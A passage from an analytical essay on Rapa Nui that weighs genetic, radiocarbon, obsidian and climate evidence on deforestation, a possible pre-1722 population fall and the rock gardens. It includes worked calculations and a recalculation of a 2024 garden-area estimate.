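(1 − q)^16 = 0.01

This gives a q of 25 per cent. The next table repeats both calculations for faster losses. Its last column is for a 50-year-old who remembers the forest as it was when she was ten.

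| Time taken | Equal numbers: first generation | Equal numbers: second-last generation | Equal shares: every generation | Equal shares: over 40 years of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 years | 6% | 50% | 25% | 37% |
| 200 years | 13% | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| 100 years | 25% | 50% | 68% | 84% |

Nobody knows how much forest has to disappear before a person notices. If people noticed only losses of more than a fifth in 25 years, losing the same number of palms each year over 400 years could go unnoticed for the first 300, until only a quarter remained. Over 200 years it could go unnoticed until half were left, and over 100 years it would be noticeable from the start. Losing the same share of the remaining palms each year would be noticeable from the start over all three periods, though only just over 400 years. With a threshold of 30 per cent, the 400-year loss would go unnoticed to the end.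 In the example with rats and felling, each generation loses about 15 per cent, which is below both thresholds.

The slow versions are therefore plausible for most of the decline, though if palms were lost in equal numbers, the loss would become obvious in the last few generations. The 200-year loss that Mieth and Bork propose for Poike is a doubtful case. People living near Aroi could not have missed an 80-year loss, whichever pattern it followed.

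Using these averages also assumes that everyone saw the whole island and could compare it only with their memories. But in 1500 a family at Raraku lived on almost bare land, while a thick palm forest still stood a few hours' walk away at Aroi. They could walk there to see what the old forest had looked like, without relying on memory.

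## Whether the population fell before 1722, and what drought did

Both accounts of a self-inflicted collapse can be true only if the population of Rapa Nui fell before the Dutch landed. Supporters of the ecocide theory commonly put the peak at about 15,000, while eighteenth-century visitors estimated between 1,500 and 3,000. If both estimates are correct, the island had lost 80 to 90 per cent of its people.

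Only the visitors based their population estimates on seeing the islanders. Nobody counted the islanders at the supposed peak, and estimates of how many people the land could feed depend heavily on their assumptions. DiNapoli and colleagues cite simulations that give a maximum population of either 3,500 or 17,500, depending largely on how much nitrogen the soil supplied to crops. In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (2024), Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues use evidence from the island's gardens to argue against a crash.

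The later settlement date also makes a high peak population harder to reach. If 100 people landed in 1200, they would have needed to grow by 0.65 per cent a year to number 3,000 in 1722, which is unremarkable for farmers on empty land. To reach 15,000 by 1600, they would have needed 1.25 per cent a year for four centuries, which is possible but fast. If they had landed in 400, as Diamond first believed, 0.4 per cent would have been enough.

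### Fifteen genomes

The most direct evidence against a crash comes from *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, a DNA study led by Víctor Moreno-Mayar. His team sequenced the genomes of 15 people whose remains were collected in 1877 and 1935 and taken to a Paris museum. Radiocarbon dates on 11 of them range roughly from 1670 to 1950. Because all 15 must have died before their remains were collected, the team thinks it unlikely that any were born after the slave raids of the 1860s. None had detectable European ancestry. In its analysis, the team treats them as born around 1800.

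Fifteen people can represent the island better than their number suggests, because each had up to 64 ancestors six generations earlier, in the early 1600s. Together they had up to 960, counting many of the same people more than once. However, the remains come from only two places on the island. One is La Pérouse Bay, on the north-east coast, where farming seems to have held up well, though marriage between districts would have mixed their ancestry.

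The method uses the fact that people in a small population share many recent ancestors. They inherit identical stretches of chromosome from them, so certain genetic variants turn up together more often than chance would allow. Reshuffling in each generation breaks these stretches up. If two people share an ancestor g generations back, the stretches they both inherited have an average length of about

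100 / (2g) centimorgans

A centimorgan is a length of chromosome with roughly a 1 per cent chance of breaking each time a parent passes it on. At 29 years per generation, an ancestor in the 1620s was six generations back and left shared stretches of about 8 centimorgans. An ancestor at settlement in 1250 was 19 generations back and left stretches of under 3. Geneticists can therefore learn about the 1600s from links between variants far apart on a chromosome, and about the island's founders from links between variants closer together.

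The team used these links to estimate the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with the same genetic patterns and is usually well below the head count. The estimate is lowest about 28 generations before the 15 people were born, then rises steadily, with no dip in the 1600s. But counting back 28 generations from 1800 puts that low point at about 990, at least two centuries before most specialists think anyone settled the island. Either the estimate's dates are rough, or the low point partly reflects small founding groups on other islands.

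### Which falls the DNA excludes

Different population histories can produce similar curves. The 15 people also had about 10 per cent Native American ancestry, from contact that the team dates to between 1250 and 1430, and such mixing creates extra links between variants. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues therefore simulated genomes from populations that shrank at settlement and again in a later collapse, varying the date and severity of both falls and the rate of growth after them. The main comparison shows later collapses that left 10 or 50 per cent of the population, alongside a case with no later collapse.

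The real genomes best matched simulations with no second fall, and did not fit those in which 10 to 50 per cent of the people remained. A separate check used stretches of DNA inherited in identical form from both parents, which are also more common in small populations. It ruled out only falls that left 20 per cent or less. Both methods therefore rule out a crash from 15,000 to 3,000, but only the first rules out a halving.

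The team's statistical test does not rule out a milder fall, such as the loss of a quarter or a third of the population. The team grouped all simulations that left more than half the population with those that had no fall, and found only that this combined group fits better than the severe falls.

A calculation shows why a mild fall is hard to detect. In an idealised population of effective size N, two copies of a gene have a 1/(2N) chance of coming from the same copy one generation earlier. Over six generations, the chance is roughly 6/(2N). The table starts from an invented N of 1,000 and assumes that numbers stay low for all six generations.

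| Share of the population left | Effective size | Chance of a shared origin within six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 67% | 667 | 0.45% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 100 | 3% |

Recent shared ancestry increases tenfold when a population falls to a tenth of its size, but only by half when it loses a third. The trace would be even fainter if numbers recovered within a generation or two.

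The simulated falls were also sudden and followed by growth, so a decline spread over three centuries would look different. The steadily rising estimate is weaker evidence against a long decline than against a sudden fall, because the published comparison does not include a long decline.

The simulations reject growth faster than 0.3 per cent a year after settlement. At that rate a population grows only about fourfold between 1250 and 1722, so 3,000 people in 1722 would imply more than 700 settlers, which seems too many for a few canoes. Growth that began quickly and then levelled off would avoid this problem, but the model assumes a constant rate. The high settler estimate is a good reason to take seriously the team's warning against converting effective population sizes into head counts.

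The genomes are also evidence against the idea that diseases from visiting ships killed most of the islanders long before the slave raids. The team found no major collapse before the 1800s. However, a loss shortly before these 15 people were born would have left less trace in their genomes, because shared ancestry takes generations to build up.

Outside experts received the study well. In the Science Media Centre's *No genomic evidence for 'ecocide' on Rapa Nui*, the anthropologist Lisa Matisoo-Smith, who has published with several of the study's authors on another subject, welcomes ancient DNA that finally addresses the question directly. Phillip Wilcox, a quantitative geneticist, calls it strong evidence against ecocide but criticises the team for not seeking out Rapanui oral histories of a collapse. These might reveal hardship that DNA cannot, though Mulrooney, Ladefoged and colleagues,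 in *The Myth of A.D. 1680*, share Peiser's doubts about traditions written down after the nineteenth-century crash. Neither expert discusses what size of population fall the method could miss.

### Why similar radiocarbon dates gave opposite answers

More people light more fires and leave more rubbish, so archaeologists use the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough guide to population. Lima et al. and DiNapoli et al. reached opposite conclusions, even though both took most of their dates from the same compilation, used the same pollen record and climate index, and started from the population equation in which K can change.

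| | Lima and colleagues | DiNapoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 244, from 95 listed sites | 201, from 47 locations |
| Ceremonial sites | About 70 dates, by DiNapoli's count | None; only homes and food production |
| Method | Fit the equation directly to a smoothed curve of dates | Simulate sets of dates, with their errors, and compare them with the real set |
| Population before 1722 | Falls in 1430–1550 and 1640–1700 | Grows steadily |

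Much of the difference comes from how they turn a radiocarbon measurement into calendar years. Where the conversion curve is steep, a measurement corresponds to a narrow range of years, and where it is flat, to a wide one. Lima's team gave every date the same total weight, so a date with a narrow range adds more weight to each year in that range. A date spread evenly over 50 years adds 2 per cent of its weight to each year, while one spread over 150 years adds 0.67 per cent. The curve is steep between about 1375 and 1500, so the dates would seem to show a boom then and a crash afterwards even if the population had stayed the same.

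Lima's team tried to remove such effects by averaging over 100 years, but this cannot remove a distortion that lasts about a century. A second strong objection from DiNapoli's team is that Lima's first supposed collapse falls within a period when dates were still unusually plentiful compared with the straight-line growth that Lima's team used as a baseline. Errors in counting sites also gave the Anakena settlement too much influence, because its dates appeared under about 15 different names.

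The argument for climate as a cause also has problems. When Lima's team let either palm cover or the climate index change the carrying capacity, the share of variation that the model predicted rose from 61 to 90 per cent. But the fit used only about 22 points, 30 years apart, from a curve averaged over 100 years, so neighbouring points were far from independent. Palm cover mostly fell over the period and the index drifted towards drier conditions, so anything else that changed gradually might have fitted about as well. The index is also a weak guide to the island's weather. Its correlation with modern rainfall is −0.34, so it accounts for only about 12 per cent of the year-to-year variation.

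DiNapoli's team handled the dating errors better. For each of four models, they tried 250,000 combinations of parameters and kept the 1,000 whose simulated dates came closest to the real ones. Carrying capacity was constant in one model and varied with palm cover, climate or both in the other three. All four showed growth until 1722, and the data were not enough to distinguish between them.

This result is weaker than it sounds, partly because none of the models can show a fall caused by war or an epidemic. In the model with a constant carrying capacity, the population starts below the limit and rises towards it, so it cannot fall. In the others, it can fall only because of palms or the climate index. The estimates are also very uncertain. For a one-unit rise in the climate index, the 90 per cent range runs from a 24 per cent cut in carrying capacity to a 49 per cent increase.

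The sample is also small. After combining dates from the same site that lay close together, the team had 110 groups of dates over 650 years, or about 17 a century. If the true rate fell by a third, the next century would have about 11, but chance alone often produces a difference of five or six between numbers that small. A fall of 80 per cent would leave three or four, which would be much easier to detect. Radiocarbon dates from the late 1600s are also hard to distinguish from those of the next two centuries, which helps explain why the bones in the DNA study had such wide date ranges.

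The results of DiNapoli and his colleagues undermine Lima's evidence that the population declined before European contact. The team goes further and writes that the results "falsify" claims of such a decline. But it also says that its sample may be too small to tell whether palms and climate mattered, and a sample with that limitation cannot rule out a modest fall.

The two teams also disagree over platform building. Lima's team notes that an earlier study by DiNapoli and others puts the peak of construction around 1450 and a slowdown after 1550, much like the population curve Lima's team found. DiNapoli's team emphasises that building continued. Both descriptions can be correct, but neither shows how many people there were, since clans can build fewer platforms without losing members.

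### Farming declined in some districts and grew in others

Obsidian, a volcanic glass, can be used to date human activity without radiocarbon. After someone chips it, water slowly enters the fresh surface, and the amount of water shows how long ago it was chipped. Stevenson and colleagues (2015), in *Variation in Rapa Nui (Easter Island) land use*, used such dates to trace when people worked the land in different parts of the island. Cohen (2015), in *Easter Island Mystery*, describes the three districts for which Stevenson's team also had climate and soil data, and Science News gives the dates.

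| District | Rain | Soil nutrients | Land use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the north-west coast | Low | Fairly high | Declines from about 1660 |
| Inland, on the mountain | High | Low | Expands from about 1200, declines from about 1705–1710 |
| Near the north-east coast | Intermediate | Fairly high | Grows from the late 1600s until at least 1850 |

Poorer land failed first, which is good evidence that some communities were in difficulty before 1722 and counts against the view that all the trouble began with Europeans. It is much weaker evidence that the total population fell, because families who left the dry north-west may have moved to the north-east. Oliver Chadwick, who co-wrote the study, told Cohen that the islanders had pushed against natural limits and had to pull back, and that this was not a violent collapse. DiNapoli's team also quotes the study's conclusion against an island-wide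 collapse. Virginia Commonwealth University's headline *Researcher uncovers surprising cause of the demise of Easter Island indigenous population* (2015) is therefore misleading.

The inland date of 1705 is also close to European contact. Water enters obsidian at a rate that depends on the temperature and moisture of the soil, and an error of 5 per cent in that rate would shift the date by about 15 years, almost to Roggeveen's visit. The decline in the north-west is dated to six decades before contact, so an error of that size would still leave it well before the visit. Lima's team left obsidian out, partly because the number of surviving pieces depends on how people made and used tools as well as on the size of the population.

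### A long drought from about 1550

Stein, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction*, estimate that the island received 600 to 800 millimetres less rain a year between 1550 and 1720 than in the previous three and a half centuries. The island now gets about 1,100 millimetres a year.

They worked from the waxy coating of leaves preserved in two cores, one from the Aroi wetland and one from a floating mat of reeds in Rano Kao. Plants make this wax with hydrogen from the water they take up. On Rapa Nui, years with more big storms bring more rain, and that rain contains less of the heavy form of hydrogen. The team measured this relationship in modern rainfall from 1991 to 2018:

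heavy hydrogen = 7.9 − 1.4 × (annual rain in mm / 100)

The left-hand side is a difference from a standard, in parts per thousand. After allowing for the way plants alter hydrogen when they make wax, the team found that rain at Aroi contained 10.4 parts per thousand more heavy hydrogen after 1550 than before. Dividing by 1.4 and multiplying by 100 gives a drop in rainfall of about 750 millimetres a year. The same calculation for Rano Kao gives a drop of about 620 millimetres.

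It is fairly certain that the island became drier. Both cores indicate drying, and the sediment in Rano Raraku's lake has a gap from 1550 to 1720, which would fit the lake having dried out. *A multi-decadal geochemical record from Rano Aroi (Easter Island/Rapa Nui)* (2021) also describes the gaps and mixing that complicate the pollen record, which are a reason for some caution. Stein's team also had to consider whether the wax changed simply because other plants replaced the palms, which happened at Aroi at almost the same time as the drought began. The mix of wax molecules hardly changed while the palms disappeared, which suggests that the source of the wax stayed much the same.

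The size of the drought is less certain. Annual rainfall accounts for only about 27 per cent of the modern variation in heavy hydrogen. If the team had fitted the line to predict rain from hydrogen, instead of hydrogen from rain, it would have found a fall in annual rainfall of only about 170 to 200 millimetres. The team's choice is defensible because yearly scatter should average out over centuries, but this assumes that nothing else changed heavy hydrogen levels for 170 years. Evaporation also concentrates heavy hydrogen in the lake at Rano Kao, so drier air over the water, rather than less rain, may explain some of the change there. Even a smaller drought could have mattered. Between 2010 and 2017 the island had about 370 millimetres less rain a year than in the previous two decades, and Rano Raraku dried up.

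The new record fits poorly with Lima's account of the population. Lima's team dates the first decline it links to a drying climate to 1430–1550, before the main drought. The wettest point at Rano Kao, around 1470, falls within that period. Only the supposed decline of 1640 to 1700 falls within the drought.

Stein's team dates the disappearance of the palms at Aroi to between about 1520 and 1620, so drought may have weakened or killed some of them, or helped fires spread. Clearing at the other two craters began centuries earlier, so drought cannot explain it.

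### Whether the drought changed Rapanui society

Platform building slowed from about 1550. The islanders also took up the birdman cult, in which leaders gained power through a ritual athletic contest rather than descent from the first settlers. Activity at Orongo, the cult's centre on the rim of Rano Kao, increased between about 1600 and 1650.

Stein's team suggests that drought might have contributed by changing which water sources people could rely on. With the lake beside the statue quarry dry, Rano Kao's more reliable water would have become more valuable. Many communities also drank from coastal groundwater seeps, which often had platforms nearby. The seeps survived the recent drought because water takes 10 to 50 years to pass through the main aquifer. A drought of more than a century could have outlasted this reserve and made the seeps too salty to drink, leaving clans less reason to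 mark them with platforms.

This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly that the dates coincide. Platform building had peaked by about 1450, a century before the drought. The forest was shrinking in the same period, so a change in religion or politics after 1550 could have several causes. Valentí Rull, one of Stein's co-authors, had already argued that drought drove people from the coast to Rano Kao. DiNapoli and his colleagues replied that most of their dates came from coastal settlements and showed no drop in activity. In an interview with the Columbia Climate School, Stein says that the social changes are hard to date precisely and that it is still unclear how less rain would have caused hardship.

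Differences between farming districts give some support to the drought explanation. The driest district declined first, though about a century after the rain failed. The wet inland district also declined, but poor soil is a better explanation there. Drought may have contributed to some of the decline, but it probably does not explain all of it.

Anyone who worked at the quarry would have known that the lake at Rano Raraku had dried up, whatever they thought had caused it. The loss of a few palms a year would have been easier to overlook.

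### How large a fall is still possible

The table applies the genetic and radiocarbon evidence to several possible histories. The populations in the second and fourth rows are invented. The third row is the "slow demise" in Brandt and Merico's model.

| Possible history | Share left | Genomes | Radiocarbon dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash from 15,000 to 3,000 in the 1600s | 20% | Both checks reject it | A crash this large should show, and does not |
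| A sudden halving, from 6,000 to 3,000 | 50% | One check rejects it | Might not show |
| A slow fall from 6,670 to 3,000 over more than three centuries | 45% | The rising estimate counts against it, less firmly | Might not show |
| A fall from 4,500 to 3,000 | 67% | Cannot exclude it | Would probably not show |
| People move between districts and the total stays level | 100% | Fits | Fits |

The famous population crash on Rapa Nui before 1722 almost certainly did not happen. Stein's team goes too far when it says an "abundance of evidence" makes clear that the population was stable. A temporary loss of a quarter or a third of the population during the drought would fit everything found so far, although there is no good evidence that it happened.

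Even if the population held steady, people may have gone hungry in bad years without many dying, or worked longer for the same amount of food. To find out, archaeologists have to look at what the islanders grew and ate.

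## Rock gardens as evidence of adaptation to deforestation

The people of Rapa Nui grew sweet potato as their staple crop, along with yams, taro, bananas, sugar cane and bottle gourds. The island's volcanic soil is old, weathered and short of nutrients. According to Davis and colleagues, farmers first coped with the poor soil by burning palms, and later relied increasingly on rock gardens. If these gardens made up for what the palms had provided, the islanders could have lost their forest without going hungry.

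### How stones help a crop

Farmers made three types of rock garden, though the types overlap. In veneer gardens, they laid fist-sized stones on the surface. In lithic mulch gardens, in the narrow sense of the term, they mixed broken rock into the top 20 to 25 centimetres of soil. In boulder gardens, they also set large stones on top.

Stones on the surface make the air above a garden more turbulent. This lowers daytime highs, raises nighttime lows and weakens the wind that dries out leaves. Boulders presumably block the most wind, since they stand higher. The stones also shade the soil, so less water evaporates, and they keep down weeds, as Bower (2024) notes in *New study challenges the idea that Rapa Nui islanders caused an 'ecocide'*.

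Broken rock can also supply plants with minerals. Rain gradually washes minerals out of old soil, but freshly broken, unweathered rock surfaces still have some to release. Smaller pieces expose more surface. A cube of rock 10 centimetres across has a surface area of 600 square centimetres, but broken into 1-centimetre cubes it has 6,000. Crushed rock mixed into the soil should therefore supply more minerals than a layer of whole stones.

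Volcanic rock, however, contains hardly any nitrogen. Polynesian farms got nitrogen mainly from rain and from microbes that break down dead sugar cane and other plants. Stones could slow the soil's loss of nitrogen but could not add much.

Islanders also grew crops inside circular stone walls called *manavai*. *Spatial Analysis of Prehistoric Garden Features on Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)* (Kott, Lee and colleagues, 2015) puts the number of *manavai* at more than 1,000, although nobody had fully mapped them.

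### When farmers began to lay stones

It is hard to say when rock gardens first appeared or how quickly they spread, because radiocarbon dating does not work on stone, and charcoal in the soil beneath the stones may come from an earlier fire.

Farming in general is better dated than the rock gardens. *Identification of breadfruit (Artocarpus altilis) and South American crops* describes two sites. At Ahu Te Niu, soil from roughly the thirteenth to fifteenth centuries contains starch that researchers cautiously identify as yam, sweet potato, taro and bottle gourd. At the Rano Raraku quarry, people seem to have farmed the slopes from the fourteenth century until the early nineteenth. The palms there had largely gone by about 1550, so farming continued for some 250 years afterwards.

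This is good evidence that people could still farm at the quarry without the forest, but it does not show that stones made this possible. The archaeologists Sarah Sherwood and Jo Anne Van Tilburg, who excavated there, told Bower that the soil was exceptionally fertile and did not need rock gardens.

Better dates would help show why farmers made the gardens. If farmers laid stones soon after each patch of forest disappeared, that would suggest they were replacing the shelter and nutrients they had lost. If most gardens date from after 1550, the long drought is at least as likely a reason. If the first settlers already made rock gardens, the gardens were a way of coping with wind and poor soil and had little to do with deforestation. Farmers in many other parts of the world have used stones in the same way.

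### What the bones show about diet

Fish and other sea animals usually contain more of the heavy forms of carbon and nitrogen than most land plants. Some of these atoms end up in the bones of people who eat the animals, so chemists can use bones to estimate how much of a person's food came from the sea.

Jarman, Larsen and colleagues (2017) applied this approach in *Diet of the prehistoric population of Rapa Nui*, whose full title includes the phrase "shows environmental adaptation and resilience". Hunt and Lipo were among the co-authors. Amy Commendador and colleagues published a further analysis in 2019. Davis and colleagues cite both studies for the statement that land foods made up nearly half of the diet, but later cite the 2019 study for a marine share of 35 to 45 per cent. These figures do not quite agree, since the first leaves more than half for seafood. Either way, the islanders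 ate a lot of seafood, even though they supposedly could no longer build proper canoes.

Finding out whether people ate less fish as the trees disappeared would take well-dated bones from before and after, because an overall share does not show change over time. Estimates based on collagen, the main protein in bone, mostly reflect the protein people ate. Sweet potato is largely starch, so it may have supplied more of their energy than those estimates suggest.

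### How much of the island the gardens covered

Ladefoged, Flaws and Stevenson (2013) made the first island-wide estimate of the area covered by rock gardens in *The distribution of rock gardens on Rapa Nui*. From visible and near-infrared satellite images, they estimated between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres, or 3 to 13 per cent of the island. They also cite early European descriptions that suggest about 10 per cent.

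In tests, their method found only about a third of the known gardens, and between a quarter and a third of the land it marked as garden was something else. Missed gardens make the total too low, but Davis and colleagues think the land wrongly marked as garden raised it by more, because the earlier map includes roads, lava flows and patches of vegetation.

For their own map, Davis and colleagues used shortwave infrared, which is better at picking up differences in moisture and minerals. They recorded 40 gardens on the ground, covering 3.1 hectares, along with samples of bare soil, bedrock, grass, trees and built-up land. They trained several computer models on four-fifths of these samples and tested them on the rest. The best model correctly identified 83 per cent of the test samples, a measure known as recall. This figure seems to be an average over all six kinds of land, since the paper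 gives a rate of just over 78 per cent for gardens alone. The team then spent about two hours removing obvious errors by hand, which left 0.76 square kilometres of garden, less than half a per cent of the island.

The test results are weaker evidence for this total than they appear, because gardens are so rare. The model correctly rejected just over 96 per cent of test samples that were not gardens. If it did equally well elsewhere, it could still have wrongly marked almost 4 per cent of the island. That is more than 6 square kilometres, about eight times the garden area on the final map. Either the model made far fewer mistakes outside the test samples, or the team removed most of what it had marked. In the second case, the total depends heavily on judgements the team made in two hours.

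The team says it probably missed gardens too small to show up in images with a resolution of 3.7 metres. It also left out the town of Hanga Roa, and modern building and ploughing have disturbed about 25 square kilometres in all. Davis and colleagues doubt that many gardens disappeared this way, since archaeologists have found none in some of the disturbed areas.

Christopher Stevenson, who worked on the 2013 map, has a more serious objection. He told Bower that the training data came from near the coast, and that the new map shows no gardens on the middle slopes of the island's largest volcano, where he says there are many. Davis and colleagues state that their samples came from all over the island. But *The Surface Rock Gardens of Prehistoric Rapa Nui*, which Stevenson co-wrote with Baer, Ladefoged and others, had already reported that fieldwork was challenging the belief that most food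 came from the coast. Even the most cautious version of the 2013 map has about 245 hectares of garden in the wetter uplands, three times as much as Davis and colleagues found on the whole island. Archaeologists could settle whether the new map misses upland gardens by walking a random sample of the upland slopes.

### How many people the land could feed

In *Rain, Sun, Soil, and Sweat*, Puleston, Ladefoged and colleagues (2017) instead estimated how much land could have grown sweet potatoes indefinitely, with or without stones. They sampled soils, set up six weather stations, and excluded land that was too dry, too cool, too high or too poor in nutrients. This ruled out most land with more than 1,300 millimetres of rain a year, because so much rain washes minerals out of the soil. They added the 245 hectares of upland gardens from the 2013 map to the remaining 2,889 hectares, for a total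 of 3,134 hectares, or about 19 per cent of the island.

Puleston and colleagues then simulated how nitrogen moves between soil, plants and air. Nobody has measured how much nitrogen microbes added on Rapa Nui, so they used a low rate of 4.8 kilograms per hectare a year and a high rate of 20, based on measurements from Hawaii. The table gives the harvests in tonnes per planted hectare.

| Farming pattern | Low nitrogen | High nitrogen |
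|---|---|---|
| Crops every year | 1.46 | 5.10 |
| Five years of crops, five of rest | 2.38 | 8.00 |
| Three years of crops, fifteen of rest | 5.61 | 17.60 |

Finally, they put these harvests into a population model in which hunger lowers births and raises deaths until the two balance. With little nitrogen, the island runs short of labour before it runs short of land. A hectare planted every year then feeds only about 1.5 people, and one Polynesian farmer could work slightly less than a hectare. If half the working-age adults farm, each farmer has to feed another adult as well as the children, and the population cannot sustain itself. It survives if more people farm or if they rest the land for longer.

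The low-nitrogen populations that survive average about 3,500 people, and the high-nitrogen ones about 17,500. Puleston and colleagues think the true maximum population was closer to the higher figure, although they say no evidence clearly supports either nitrogen rate.

Lipo, DiNapoli and Hunt (2018) criticized that choice in a commentary in the same journal. They argue that an average over many scenarios is not an estimate of what happened, and that the low rate is at least as likely as the high one. They add that if 17,500 people had lived there, archaeologists should find denser villages, fortifications and more fatal injuries. They also cite defects in tooth enamel, which form when children are hungry or ill, as a sign that food limited the population. This evidence supports a low carrying capacity, but it also suggests that life was hard.

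They also object that in the model every year is alike. If a population grows by 20 per cent in a good year and shrinks by 20 per cent in a bad one, the average change is zero, but the population ends at 96 per cent of its original size (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). Variable harvests therefore keep a population below the level that the same average harvest every year could support. Puleston and colleagues had accepted in their original paper that droughts would lower their estimates, but did not say by how much.

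Puleston, Ladefoged and colleagues (2018) replied in *Response* three months later, but neither side had the most important measurement, the rate at which nitrogen entered the island's soil. The objections still show that 17,500 is a possible maximum under favourable assumptions, but a poor estimate of the actual population.

### Seventy-six hectares or 760

Davis and colleagues used the same harvests to work out how many people their mapped gardens could have fed. A tonne of sweet potato a year provides 2,809 kilocalories a day, and they allow each person 2,785, so

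people fed = hectares × tonnes per hectare × 2,809 / 2,785

Assuming crops every year and plenty of nitrogen, researchers estimate a population of 3,901. They conclude that rock gardens alone could not have supported more than 4,000 people.

However, their table enters the gardens as 760 hectares. A square kilometre is 100 hectares, so 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, and the formula then gives

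76 × 5.09 × 2,809 / 2,785 ≈ 390

The figure of 760 hectares is almost certainly the mistake. It exceeds the lowest 2013 estimate of 490 hectares, yet the new paper's main finding is that gardens covered much less than that. Lipo gives the area as 0.29 square miles in Honolulu Civil Beat's *Rocks On Rapa Nui Tell The Story Of A Small Resilient Population* (2024). Archaeology Magazine's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?* (2024) gives 185 acres and repeats the figure of 3,900 people in the next sentence. Both areas are about 75 hectares.

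No correction seems to have appeared. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) put their data online a month before the paper came out, and the deposit lists no later version. None of the critics Bower quotes mentions the problem. The figure of 390 is a recalculation from the published table, and neither side has put it forward. The next table applies the same formula to each estimate of area, assuming that people planted all the land every year.

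| Land | Hectares | People fed, low nitrogen | People fed, high nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardens mapped in 2024, corrected | 76 | 110 | 390 |
| Gardens mapped in 2024, as printed | 760 | 1,120 | 3,900 |
| Gardens mapped in 2013, lowest estimate | 490 | 720 | 2,500 |
| Gardens mapped in 2013, highest estimate | 2,110 | 3,100 | 10,800 |
| All land suitable for sweet potato | 3,134 | 4,600 | 16,100 |

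The correction also means that the paper's population estimate no longer matches early visitors' reports. Davis and colleagues average their six scenarios to about 2,000 people, then add half for seafood and other crops to reach 3,000, roughly what Europeans reported. With 76 hectares, the same steps give about 300. Since the visitors saw far more people than that, the mapped gardens cannot have been the main source of food. The model omits the effects of stones, which may have raised yields, but to feed 3,901 people, 76 hectares would have to produce about 51 tonnes per hectare every year, ten times the high-nitrogen figure.

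Even if the hectares were right, the table would still be wrong to label all 3,134 hectares from *Rain, Sun, Soil, and Sweat* as rock garden. Only 245 of them were, and the rest was land where sweet potatoes could grow without stones. Without the upland gardens, the remaining 2,889 hectares could still feed about 14,800 people in the high-nitrogen case, so the new map hardly changes the estimate it was meant to overturn.

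The early visitors' figure of 3,000 islanders is still easy to explain. If the islanders got 40 per cent of their food from the sea, their land had to feed the equivalent of 1,800 people. At the high-nitrogen yield, the gardens could feed at most 390 of them, and the rest would need about 275 hectares of ordinary fields. At the low yield, the gardens could feed only 110, and the rest would need about 1,150 hectares. The island had enough suitable land in either case.

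So the area of the gardens cannot be used to set an upper limit on the population. Smithsonian Magazine's *Easter Island Did Not Collapse From Overuse of Resources After All* reports that the archaeologist Sue Hamilton also thinks it could be hard to estimate population from garden area. The case against a crash before 1722 therefore has to rely on the genomes and, less firmly, the radiocarbon dates.

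### What a garden shows about the farmer who made it

A small area of rock garden is still modest evidence against overshoot. If the population had far outgrown its food supply, hungry farmers would have had good reason to cover much more land with stones. They apparently did not, which suggests that ordinary fields were usually good enough. Alternatively, breaking and carrying rock may have taken more work than the extra harvest was worth, or the missing gardens may be in the uplands, as Stevenson says.

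But if the gardens were so few, they are also weaker evidence that the islanders adapted on a large scale. Hunt and Lipo's account of resourceful farmers depends on gardens that fed a good part of the population, so it is difficult to combine with the argument from the 2024 map, which depends on the gardens being too small to feed many people. The islanders may have adapted in other ways, by resting their fields, planting different crops or moving to better soil, but the map of rock gardens does not show this.

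It is also unclear how well the gardens worked. Sherwood and Van Tilburg told Bower that nobody knows which ones were in use at the same time, and that the gardens might have been "unsuccessful adaptations that inadequately fed a fast-growing population". Lima and colleagues credit stone mulching with preventing further erosion but still think the population fell.

Rock gardens show that their makers thought the crops needed help, since nobody would otherwise break up rock and spread it over a field. But a farmer can see that her plants are dry and stunted without knowing that palms once sheltered the same field. She can find out whether stones help by comparing plots with and without them in a single season, while recognizing the loss of the forest requires a comparison over generations. The gardens are therefore good evidence that people saw the local problem, but almost no evidence of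 whether they saw the long decline behind it.

### Successful adaptation as creeping normality

In an NPR essay drawing on J. B. MacKinnon's book *The Once and Future World*, the journalist Robert Krulwich finds the islanders' successful adaptation at least as frightening as a collapse. He and MacKinnon accept much of Hunt and Lipo's account, in which the islanders lost their forest and most of their birds but lived on rats, vegetables and whatever else they could find. Krulwich argues that people will act to prevent an ecological crisis only once they become alarmed, and that people who always manage to make do may never do so.

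He compares the islanders to travellers on a 50-year voyage who have only Tang, a powdered orange drink. Those who remember fresh juice find it poor, but once the memory fades, they begin to think Tang is delicious.

On this view, adapting well is a form of creeping normality. In Diamond's version, the unnoticed decline eventually leads to hunger and war, which show people that something has gone wrong. In Krulwich's version, each adjustment removes the discomfort that might have made people ask what they had lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss of shelter and soil cuts the harvest by 5 per cent in each generation, and that new methods then raise it by 5 per cent. After ten generations, the harvest is still within 3 per cent of its original size. A family that judges its situation by the harvest would see no reason for alarm, even though the forest has gone.

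A steady food supply would not rule out a harmful trend, because the islanders also lost seabirds, firewood and the timber for large canoes, which more sweet potatoes could not replace. Evidence against a population crash therefore refutes Diamond's claim that the society collapsed, but not his claim that the islanders gradually forgot how forested the island had been.

Krulwich's facts are less reliable than his reasoning. He repeats a claim that rock gardens covered a tenth of the island, more than 20 times the area shown on the 2024 map. He also cites MacKinnon's report that islanders' skeletons show less malnutrition than those of Europeans at the time. That may be true, but the enamel defects suggest that some children still went hungry or were often ill.

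More importantly, he offers no evidence that the islanders forgot the forest, only that they managed without it. They could have remembered it well and thought the gardens a fair exchange. Anthropologists who call this success and writers who call it forgetting are interpreting the same bones and stones. If every successful adjustment counts as proof of forgetting, nothing the islanders did could count against the idea.

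The loss of the palms was a case of creeping normality if the first settlers would have refused the treeless island of 1700 had they been offered it all at once, and their descendants accepted it only because the change came in small steps. If the settlers would have given up the palms for the fields, then the islanders made a trade and were not misled by its slow pace.

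## How archaeology can tell whether people noticed a decline

Rock gardens do not show whether their makers knew about the long loss of forest. Noticing a decline leaves no remains of its own, so archaeologists have to infer it from what people did and from any words that survive.

### Four kinds of evidence

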